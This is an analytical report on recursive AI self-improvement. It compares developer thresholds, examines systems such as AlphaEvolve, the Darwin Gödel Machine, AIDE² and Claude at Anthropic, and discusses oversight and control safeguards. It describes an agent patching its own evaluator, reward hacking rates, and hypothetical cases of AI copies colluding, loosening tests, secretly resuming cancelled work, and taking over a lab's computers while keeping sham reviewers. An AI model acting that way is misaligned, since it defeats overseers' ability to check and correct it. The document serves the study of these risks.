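Bostrom's crossover is the point where a system starts to do more for its own improvement than its developers do. Its date depends on what we count as part of the system.

Whether a system has reached the crossover can depend on where we draw its boundary, as the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues show. The factors are 3 for algorithms, 2.5 for spending and 1.5 for better hardware. Because they multiply, their logarithms give each one's share of the total growth in effective computing power, which is about 45% for algorithms, 38% for spending and 17% for hardware. If AI systems took over all the work on algorithms and kept up today's pace, a system defined as AI software would supply 45% of the growth and would not have reached the crossover. If AI products also earned all the money that companies spend on chips, and the boundary included this spending,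 the same software would be part of a system that supplied 83% of the growth and had already passed the crossover.

If the system includes its researchers, the crossover is trivial, because a laboratory that includes its staff has probably supplied most of its own improvement since it opened. The crossover is interesting only if the system excludes people, as Bostrom's contrast between system and developers requires.

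Even then, it may be impossible to divide the credit. Suppose a person has an idea for a training method and an AI system runs the 300 experiments that make it work. The improvement needed both, so all of it could be credited to either one. Percentages make sense when contributions add together, but in research the effect of one contribution often depends on the other.

The crossover also doesn't show whether improvement will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues point out, in reply to Good, that a system could do all its own research and still improve more slowly as discoveries got harder. Conversely, Burtsev's R can be above 1 in a laboratory where people do most of the work, if each improvement in AI helps them enough.

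### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies have to turn these ideas into rules about when to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This threshold defines an ability by its effect on a laboratory, and a model that crosses it requires stronger security.

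OpenAI defines "Critical" as fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It also qualifies if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and the faster pace lasts for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

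The two criteria match the two accounts, since an ability belongs to an agent and the rate of improvement belongs to the whole laboratory. But the framework attributes the rate, too, to "the model", which has to *cause* the faster progress. If OpenAI also bought many more chips that year, someone would have to work out how much of the speedup came from the model. The rate also gives a late warning, as OpenAI acknowledges by calling it a lagging indicator. At four weeks a generation, a laboratory would go through about three generations in the first three months.

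The ability could give an earlier warning if people agreed on what it meant. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, and that the framework has no criterion for distinguishing this from a superhuman research scientist. It also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, so only OpenAI judged whether its model had crossed the red line.

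These thresholds may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it to classify a new model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share, based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Because a score describes only the level one model has reached, two laboratories at the same level could be improving at very different speeds. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores over time, so outsiders can estimate its rate of progress, but not how much of that progress came from AI.

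In an essay, Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system building its successor without people. This definition also concerns an ability, though it isn't a formal safety threshold. Anthropic says securing and monitoring such systems would matter much more. A laboratory could improve its models five times as fast as before and still not meet the definition if people chose the research directions. A system that took three years to build a slightly better successor could meet it, as long as it did so without people.

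The fast laboratory would meet OpenAI's rate criterion and the slow one would meet Anthropic's definition, but a loop that runs between companies would meet neither. If two laboratories each stayed below every threshold but kept adopting each other's improvements, as in the example with a reproduction number of 1.2, somebody would have to measure both laboratories and the flow of improvements between them to detect the loop.

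## Present systems that fit neither account cleanly

Drawing a boundary around an improving process doesn't show whether any agent inside it is improving itself. Five questions help to find out:

1. What changes?
2. What proposes the change?
3. What judges it?
4. Does the changed thing make the next change?
5. Does one goal span the rounds?

In the agent account, a single system repeatedly changes itself while keeping the same goal. In the process account, different parts can make and undergo the changes, and they need not share a goal.

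Few real systems match either description on every question. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine and a later variant, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, consist of coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. AIDE², from Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research. The largest case is Anthropic, where Claude models do many of the laboratory's jobs.

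| System | What changes? | What proposes the change? | What judges it? | Does the changed thing make the next change? | Does one goal span the rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some that help to train models | Gemini models | Automatic scoring code for each problem | Only indirectly, through later Gemini models | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's scaffold | The agent itself, guided by a diagnosis | Coding tests | Yes, if the search picks it again | Only in the search program |
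| Huxley–Gödel Machine | A coding agent's scaffold | The agent itself | Coding tests, including those its descendants take | Yes, if the search picks it again | Only in the search program |
| AIDE², main run | A research agent's scaffold | A separate agent that stays fixed | Hidden tests on research tasks | No | Yes, in the separate agent |
| Anthropic | Weights, scaffolds, tools and tests | Staff and Claude models | Tests, Claude models and staff | Yes, when a new Claude takes over the work | Unknown for Claude |

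### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve needs a program to improve and code that scores any version of it. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes edits. The scoring code tests each edited version, and AlphaEvolve keeps promising ones as starting points for more edits.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. The overall saving was small because the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

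This is a closed loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. Faster training code helps to produce the next Gemini, which can then propose edits for AlphaEvolve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. But the feedback is weak. Saving 1% of the training time lets Google train for about 1% longer on the same computers, which would hardly make the next Gemini a better programmer. Each cycle also takes as long as developing a new model.

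Drexler's account describes most of AlphaEvolve's work well. The rule for assigning jobs plays no part in writing the next program, and people choose a new measure for each problem, such as idle capacity for one and running time for another. The account fits less well in one respect. AlphaEvolve improved something it depends on, so saying that it "improved itself" would be misleading but not entirely false.

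### The Darwin and Huxley–Gödel Machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an agent that rewrites itself. It keeps an archive of coding agents with different scaffolds, all running on a language model with fixed weights. In each round, a search program picks an agent from the archive. The agent edits a copy of its own code, guided by a diagnosis of its failures. The copy takes a set of coding tests and joins the archive if it still works. The search program may later pick the copy to make its own edit.

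In 2025, the system's developers reported that its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs to fix in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The edits included finer tools for viewing and changing files, and a step that compares several attempted solutions. The weights stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold. Anthropic says models have since saturated SWE-bench, so the scores are now useful mainly as a before-and-after comparison.

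The benchmarks measure c, how well an agent does its ordinary work, but not m, how well it produces better versions of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses c as a guide to m because editing an agent is a coding task. But suppose agent A solves 50% of the tests and its three children solve 44%, 45% and 46%, while agent B solves 40% and its children solve 48%, 50% and 52%. A search that selects parents by their own scores will favour A, although B produces better agents.

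The Huxley–Gödel Machine deals with this by judging an agent on the combined results of its descendants, so it would return to B and generate more children from it. This makes m part of the selection rule, but the search can estimate m only after an agent has produced some children, and a few that score well by luck could distort the estimate. The tests are still coding tests, so the search favors agents whose descendants code well.

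In both machines, a modified agent can make the next modification, as the agent account requires. But it is hard to identify a single agent that has improved, because each agent edits a copy and stays in the archive unchanged. The result is a growing family tree of agents. Zhou and colleagues classify the Darwin Gödel Machine's updates as "joint" because the agent being improved shares the work with a separate step that diagnoses its failures. They also describe a related system, Hyperagents, in which both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes improvements can be changed.

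The goal is harder still to assign to an agent. A breeder may select wheat for yield over fifty generations, but the aim belongs to the breeder and not to any of the plants. Similarly, the search program in the Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scores throughout, while each agent's only job is to make one edit. There might be no goal continuity inside the agents, even though the series moves steadily in one direction.

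### AIDE² and the ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model. It writes one version after another until it has spent a fixed budget, then submits its choice. The researchers score the submission on data the agent has never seen. With T tasks and a hidden score r for each, the agent's grade is

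g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new best version. Every version has the same budget, so none can get a higher grade just by using more computing power.

In its main run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, without changing any model's weights. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, a gain of 0.075. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older design, so a better baseline is the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, which scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Against that baseline, the gain is 0.029. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

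The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that weren't used to choose rewrites. One involved weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks covered. But an earlier version from the same run did better than the final one on two of the four, so a higher grade on the selection tasks didn't always mean better performance on other tasks.

The rewrites changed how the agent searches and what it remembers. The original always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final version chooses among five broad strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also gives the model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One added rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored high by luck, but when Srikanth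 and colleagues replayed it over the benchmark runs, it never changed which solution was chosen.

Another rewrite affected the evaluator. For one task, the hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch looks like a legitimate repair, but it can raise the agent's grade without improving its research. It can't explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks, but it does show that the agent being changed and the evaluator judging it were less separate than the design suggests.

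Srikanth and colleagues also tested for *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote small programs for graphics chips and could see how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training code to measure how much of the speedup remained. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 test cases, so the final agent and the human-built agent differed by about three cases.

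The paper calls all this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But throughout the main run, the human-built agent proposed the rewrites, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. Improving the rewritten agents therefore did not make the human-built agent better at proposing rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test" to see whether a discovered agent would run the outer loop better than the human-built one. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and used it to run the outer loop three times, for 50 steps each. The human-built agent ran three more from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the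 human-built agent, but the runs varied too much for three of each to establish a difference. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that enough further runs would cost too much.

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine each meet a different half of the agent account's requirements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, but none pursues an aim from round to round. In AIDE², the outer agent pursues a higher grade through 99 proposals, but it never changes. A system whose agent rewrote its own code while pursuing an aim across rounds would be much closer to Yudkowsky's self-improving agent. The ignition test was a step towards such a system, though the promoted agent stayed fixed after its promotion.

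### The survey's two axes

Chen and colleagues sort systems by what they improve and by who checks the improvement. A system may improve behaviour in use (including the scaffold), weights (through a training phase), the evaluator, or the research process itself. Either a person reviews every change, people audit the results of an automatic test, or nobody reviews anything. The survey calls this last arrangement a "closed loop", but in this report a loop can be closed with or without human review.

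AlphaEvolve belongs in the research category because it discovers algorithms. Automatic tests select its programs, and people decide whether to use them. The Darwin and Huxley–Gödel Machines improve scaffolds, so they belong in the behaviour-in-use category, even though the Darwin machine makes its improvements in a separate search beforehand. AIDE² fits both categories because it improves the scaffold of an agent that does research.

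None of these systems trains new weights as part of its own loop. "Self-Adapting Language Models" describes one that does, called SEAL. A language model writes its own training material, developers' software trains the model on it, and the model earns a reward if the updated version performs better. The model learns to write more useful training material, which is a way of raising m through the weights.

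AIDE² is difficult to place on the second axis because its position depends on the time period considered. Nobody approved its rewrites during the eight days, so the run can look unreviewed over a week. The arrangement can look supervised over a year, since people chose the tasks, the budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite, and Weco's staff can examine the final agent before using it in a product.

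The survey's most important distinction is between improvement against a fixed outside evaluator and improvement that also changes the evaluator. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they collected study the first kind, with people auditing the results. A single annotator checked the classification, which relied partly on keywords, so the proportions are approximate. The survey covers only published work, so it could miss the most advanced systems inside companies.

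The two axes don't record what proposes a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the main run of AIDE² could both go under "scaffold, automatic tests", although the improved agent does the next round of improving only in the first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge another omission. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods gets three entries, and nothing shows that they belong to a single developing system. Claude's work at Anthropic falls into all four categories.

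### Claude at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic. The true share could be higher, because Anthropic's records don't identify some of the lines Claude wrote, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated. But engineers directed and reviewed much of this work, and the figure gives a line of routine code the same weight as a line that changes how a model learns.

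A second figure is meant to measure research more directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to AL4 on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

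Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings that Anthropic's own models made from internal records such as Slack messages. If those models tend to overrate AI contributions, the 26% figure is too high. The same bias could also exaggerate the rise since February if newer records describe the AI's part in more detail.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews, gives some support to the general picture. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It also found that researchers used the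 models mainly as assistants. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People still supply some of the most important ideas. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So whether a person or an AI proposes a change depends on the size of the change. Claude may propose most of the edits to a training program, while a person proposes the method that the program implements.

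Claude also writes code, reviews it and judges whether other Claude sessions succeeded. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

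On Drexler's account, this is a collection of services, with one writing, one reviewing and another judging, as separate programs might. On the agent account, the same facts could describe a single system that writes its own code, approves it and helps to train its replacement.

### One agent or thirty thousand

About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint. They come from the same family of models, and many presumably share the same weights, but they may not count as one agent because shared weights don't guarantee a shared goal. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, the same network chose the moves for both sides, and each side was trying to beat the other. Likewise, an operator can ask one copy of Claude to defend a proposal and another to find its flaws.

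Separate conversations don't make the copies separate agents, either. Suppose two copies of a model, in different conversations, face Demski and colleagues' red and green button problem, where the reward depends on whether their choices match. Each could predict the other's choice by considering what it would do, so they might coordinate without exchanging a message, and a search of their messages wouldn't reveal the coordination.

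Researchers would get better evidence by watching what the copies do when their assigned jobs conflict with an aim they might share. Suppose researchers plant defects in code and assign a copy of Claude to find them. It misses 20% of the defects in code written by another company's model and 30% of those in code written by Claude. The difference could come from loyalty, but it may also arise because copies of the same model have the same blind spots.

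The researchers could then plant some arbitrary defects in Claude's code, such as a wrong unit of measurement, and others that would benefit later copies of Claude, such as one that lets their changes skip a test. If the reviewer missed 30% of each kind, a blind spot would be the simpler explanation. If it missed 30% of the arbitrary defects and 60% of those that benefit later copies, a common aim would become more plausible. Human reviewers and other companies' models would need to review the same code, in case the second kind was just harder to spot.

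Anthropic has published one result that bears on favouritism, though it didn't design the test for this purpose. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made an unhelpful choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the judge doesn't always side with AI, but it doesn't show whether the judge would prefer Claude to an equally good model from another company.

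Persistence would be another sign. Suppose a manager cancels a project and assigns its agents to other work. If they are components, the project should end. If some of them secretly keep working on it in their new jobs, or leave notes that lead later copies to resume it, they have an aim that no current assignment explains. One agent doing this could be a local fault. If agents in unrelated jobs also did it, and their actions fitted together, it would make sense to treat them as one agent with respect to that aim.

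The qualification "for that purpose" matters because the answer may differ from task to task. Thousands of copies could act as separate services when fixing bugs, translating documents or speeding up code, yet act together on one matter, such as what the next Claude should value. The copy that writes the training examples might favour certain answers, the copy that reviews the examples might approve them, and the copy that judges the new model might score it highly for giving those answers. Each could do the rest of its job properly. An investigator would have to compare their decisions on that matter across all three jobs, because any one copy's decisions could look like ordinary mistakes.

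## What the agent account leaves out about safety

An investigator can compare how copies of Claude behave in different jobs only if the jobs are separate. The agent account describes a single agent that changes itself, so she can't use it to specify what she is comparing.

An account *leaves out* a safety property if its terms can't express that property, even if the people who use the account know about it. The terms of the agent account are an agent, its goals, its abilities and the changes it makes to itself. They include no company and no release, so they can't express the fact that a company tested version 5 for a month before releasing it. Yudkowsky and Omohundro surely knew that companies test software before release. A writer can add a company and a release to the account, but it then describes a development process that includes an agent.

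Whether an omission is a problem depends on how the account is used. A street map that leaves out hills is fine for most drivers but not for a cyclist planning a route. Similarly, the agent account's omissions become a problem when a developer relies on it to decide which safeguards to build.

### What disappears inside one agent

A self-improving agent, as Drexler describes it, contains both "the development mechanism and its product".

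Suppose a laboratory is preparing version 5 of a model that writes code, and version 4 wrote much of the software that trains it. The laboratory can give the two versions different permissions because it uses version 4 for development and will release version 5 as a product. Version 4 needs access to the training software but not to customers, while version 5 will need access to customers but not to the training software. If version 5 turns out to be faulty, the laboratory can still use the unchanged version 4 to help train a replacement. If an agent introduces a fault when it rewrites itself, the faulty agent also has to make the repair.

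The separation also gives testers a fixed version to work on. If version 5 passes a test on Monday, the result still applies on Friday as long as nobody has changed it, whereas an agent that rewrites itself every night is a different program by Tuesday. A model that keeps notes between tasks may also behave differently on Friday, even with the same weights, so the laboratory would have to keep the notes unchanged too, or test the model with many different sets of them.

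Between testing and release, the people who trained version 5 hand it over to the people who will run it, and either side can refuse. The agent account has no such handover, because an agent that changes itself passes nothing to another party.

The laboratory can also test parts separately. Version 5's scaffold might include a filter that blocks dangerous commands, and engineers could give the filter 10,000 commands and count the dangerous ones it lets through. If the ability to recognise such commands exists only in an agent's weights, engineers have to ask the agent to use that ability in order to test it. An agent with its own goals might filter commands more carefully in a test than at work. Drexler makes this argument about models that predict human preferences, which developers can test away from any system with "potential incentives for deception".

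Under the agent account, an agent can check its own changes, as the Gödel machine does with proofs, but the account doesn't distinguish this from a check by someone else. Independent reviews and exercises in which one team attacks what another has built both need more than one party. Drexler mentions an argument that a second agent wouldn't help, because highly capable agents with the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions would be effectively equivalent. If so, only systems that differ from the one they criticise would be useful as critics.

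In the agent account, people design the agent, give it its first goals, and later benefit or suffer from what it does, but no engineer has to approve its later versions. Researchers do ask whether an agent would let people switch it off, but that question is about the agent's attitude to people, not about whether its next version needs their approval.

### Constraining a release from outside

Drexler lists six ways developers can constrain a system without understanding how it represents information internally. The last column of the table below gives an invented example of each.

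| Means of constraint | What it limits | Possible use on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Which information the system receives | The training data contain nothing about the laboratory's security |
| Model distillation | How much information it holds | A smaller model learns to imitate the large one, and the laboratory releases only the smaller one |
| Checkpoint and restart | What it retains | After each job, the laboratory restores the version it tested |
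| Focused curricula | What it learns to do | Version 5 practises writing code but not negotiating |
| Composition of specialists | How much any one part does | One model plans the experiments and another writes the code |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Abilities the task doesn't need | Training penalises computation that doesn't improve the code |

Knowledge metering works because a system can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. Drexler acknowledges that a system can infer some of what it lacks, but only so much, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. But developers may find it hard to tell what information a model lacks. Version 5 might work out much of the laboratory's security from the code it edits every day, even if it never sees a description of it.

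Drexler argues that optimisation can constrain a system, although people usually expect it to add power. Strong pressure to do one task efficiently removes abilities that the task doesn't need, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. This argument is convincing for a translation program but less so for large language models, because their developers train them on a very wide range of material and sell them partly for their breadth.

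All six methods need someone outside the system to set and maintain the limit. For example, if version 5 could rewrite its own scaffold, it could save its notes somewhere the restart doesn't reach.

### What people can catch

People catch different faults through participation, guidance and monitoring, the three kinds of human involvement Drexler describes. Suppose version 4 proposes 400 changes to the software that will train and test version 5, and change 212 loosens one of the tests.

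An engineer who reads every change before it goes in is participating. Reading all 400 changes at 40 a day takes her ten working days, and she has a fair chance of noticing change 212. If the laboratory drops her review, all 400 can go in within an hour. A manager who guides the work sets targets for version 5 and checks its scores, but the loosened test makes those scores look better. A security team that monitors the work watches network traffic, computing use and the new model's abilities. It would notice if training used twice the planned computing power, and could stop the release, but it would probably miss one edited test.

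Guidance and monitoring needn't delay the work, but they don't provide the kind of protection the engineer gave by spending ten days reading the 400 changes. A laboratory that wants both speed and this protection needs another reader, and Drexler proposes that AI systems do much of the criticism.

### Options that people have to use

A laboratory whose rival is a month behind can cut a month of testing to a day. The process still has a developer, a product and a handover, but they now protect people much less. Drexler himself writes that following the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors", and that his means of control "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling powerful agents. He lists them as options for developers to choose among as they gain experience, and doesn't claim that any one will be necessary or sufficient. The process account helps a regulator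 identify what the laboratory gave up when it cut the testing, but it doesn't replace the lost testing.

Even a laboratory that uses all its critics may get less from them than it expects. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get through. More generally, if each misses a fraction q and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

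q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, that comes to 5.5%. How much a second reviewer helps therefore depends heavily on ρ, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How alike the errors are

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with trusted answers. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two reviewers each missed 10% of faults and their errors had this correlation, they would both miss about 6% of faults, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

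Using a second reviewer from another company may not help much. Across the six frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's three Gemini models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a modest benefit from switching models. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. However, these figures don't cover the faults that both reviewers missed, which are the ones that get through.

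A less capable reviewer can still be useful. The frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but on these averages, a frontier model and a small one would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, about the same as for two frontier models. However, the small model would raise far more false alarms, which someone would have to deal with.

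The correlation between models' errors seems to rise as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity. If this trend continues, each generation produced by a closed loop might catch more faults on its own but add less as a second opinion.

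A reviewer can share blind spots with other reviewers and with the author of the work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A laboratory that uses version 5 of its model to check version 4's code is also having a model grade a weaker one from the same company.

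Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

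k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Some of the errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but that wouldn't make the judges more independent.

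Agreement between models can still be good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement can identify correct reasoning better than models trained to check each step. But on about 2% of the science questions examined, all four models agreed on a wrong answer for a shared reason, so a vote among them could not have revealed the error. In one minor case, they all gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

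Some results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether AI agents' work met written requirements. This resembles reviewing a release more than answering exam questions does. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 was unusually strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

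A small overlap doesn't prove that the errors are independent, though, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model is wrong. Suppose the overlap is the share of the two models' combined errors that both of them make. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would overlap by about 5%, so an overlap of 16% would indicate a correlation. If each were wrong 30% of the time, independent errors would overlap by about 18%, and 16% would indicate no correlation.

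People may be better than another model at supplying a different view. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range between human forecasters. Forecasting differs from code review, and few of these experiments resemble a search for faults in training software. Still, the engineer who reads 40 changes a day could be worth keeping even if she misses more faults than an AI reviewer, as long as she misses different ones.

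### Critics that cooperate

Correlated errors can be unintentional, as when two reviewers miss change 212 because both learned the same bad habit. Drexler was more concerned with collusion, in which AI systems deliberately deceive the people who consult them. He thought collusion was easier among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions and can see what the others do. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, especially if each makes a single decision, can't see the others' actions and could spoil the deception by itself. He concluded that collusion is "fragile and easily disrupted", because good problem-solving systems would have the features that make it harder anyway.

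The conditions are sensible, but present laboratories don't meet all of them. When copies of one model write the code, review it and judge the result, the reviewers share a history with the author and with each other. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had acted together. A laboratory therefore has to check that its reviewers are separate in practice.

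### If one agent controls the process

A defender of the agent account can accept all of this and reply that the safeguards are temporary. If version 5 gains control of the laboratory's computers, the tests, the handover and the second reviewer will last only as long as version 5 leaves them in place. It might even keep them for appearance, with reviewers that approve whatever it proposes. What happens next depends on version 5's goals, which the agent account was designed to address.

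In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo gives a reason to expect this situation eventually. He argues that people will become able to build unified agents with unbounded goals, and that these agents will overtake collections of services because they have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. He doesn't trust global coordination to stop people from building the agents. Ngo thinks services are much less likely than the agents to cause an existential catastrophe, and concludes, with less confidence, that technical researchers should concentrate on the agents.

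Drexler also expects someone to build such agents, but hopes that by then people will be using highly capable services to provide security and to work out how to control the agents. This reply relies on the same critics whose independence is in doubt, so its strength depends on how well they have performed by then.

The defender is right about what happens once an agent has control, but the agent has to gain control first. Until then, version 5 is a product that someone has to test, approve and give access to, and people can refuse at each step. The safeguards are most useful in this period, and someone who uses only the agent account cannot say which of them the agent got past.

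People can also remove the safeguards themselves. A laboratory under pressure might remove an engineer because she is slow, then a second reviewer because it rarely disagrees with the first, and then a month of testing because an earlier version caused no trouble. Each decision could look reasonable at the time. By the time an agent could take control, few people might be left in a position to stop it.

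## What the process account leaves out about safety

The process account leaves out goal continuity, in the same sense that the agent account leaves out releases. It covers tasks, products, evaluators, releases and the people responsible for them. Version 5 of a model is the product of one round and a tool in the next, and nobody can state in those terms whether version 9 still pursues version 5's aims. Someone using the account to explain how a laboratory lost its reviewers can describe exactly which check was removed, who removed it and which versions skipped it, but will find it harder to describe what the models were trying to do.

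The process account includes only the aims of clients. A hospital, for example, wants its urgent X-rays at the top of the list, and the software sorts them. If version 5 picked up an aim in training that nobody asked for, the account could not describe it. A laboratory can add a test of each model's aims to its pipeline, but whoever writes the test has to treat the model as having aims of its own, which is an idea from the agent account.

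Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their survey, whose two axes don't show whether the criterion for improvement is still the right one. They decided against a third axis for continuity because they knew of no measurement in the 1,250 papers they surveyed that could be used to place work along it.

### Gradual loss

Suppose a laboratory's models reliably tell their operators about their own mistakes. In an invented example, each new version keeps this property with probability 0.99. The chance that it survives 50 versions is

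0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If checks catch and repair nine losses in ten, the risk falls from 1% to 0.1% per version, and the chance that a property survives 50 versions rises to 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. But if a laboratory must preserve 20 properties, all equally at risk and protected by the same kind of checks, the chance that every one survives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

These sums assume independence, meaning that the risk at each step is the same whatever happened before, and real risks may not work like that. Suppose a laboratory's training method is either harmless, with no risk, or harmful, with a 2% risk per version, and the laboratory thinks the two equally likely. The risk for the next version is still 1% on average, but the chance of surviving 50 versions is now (1 + 0.98⁵⁰) / 2, or about 0.68. This is the average of two possible chances, 1 if the method is harmless and about 0.36 if it is harmful.

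The checks may not be independent either. The 0.95 figure is based on the assumption that a missed loss is permanent. That is too pessimistic if the check on the next version has an independent chance of finding the loss, but about right if every check misses the same problems, as reviewers built on similar models often do.

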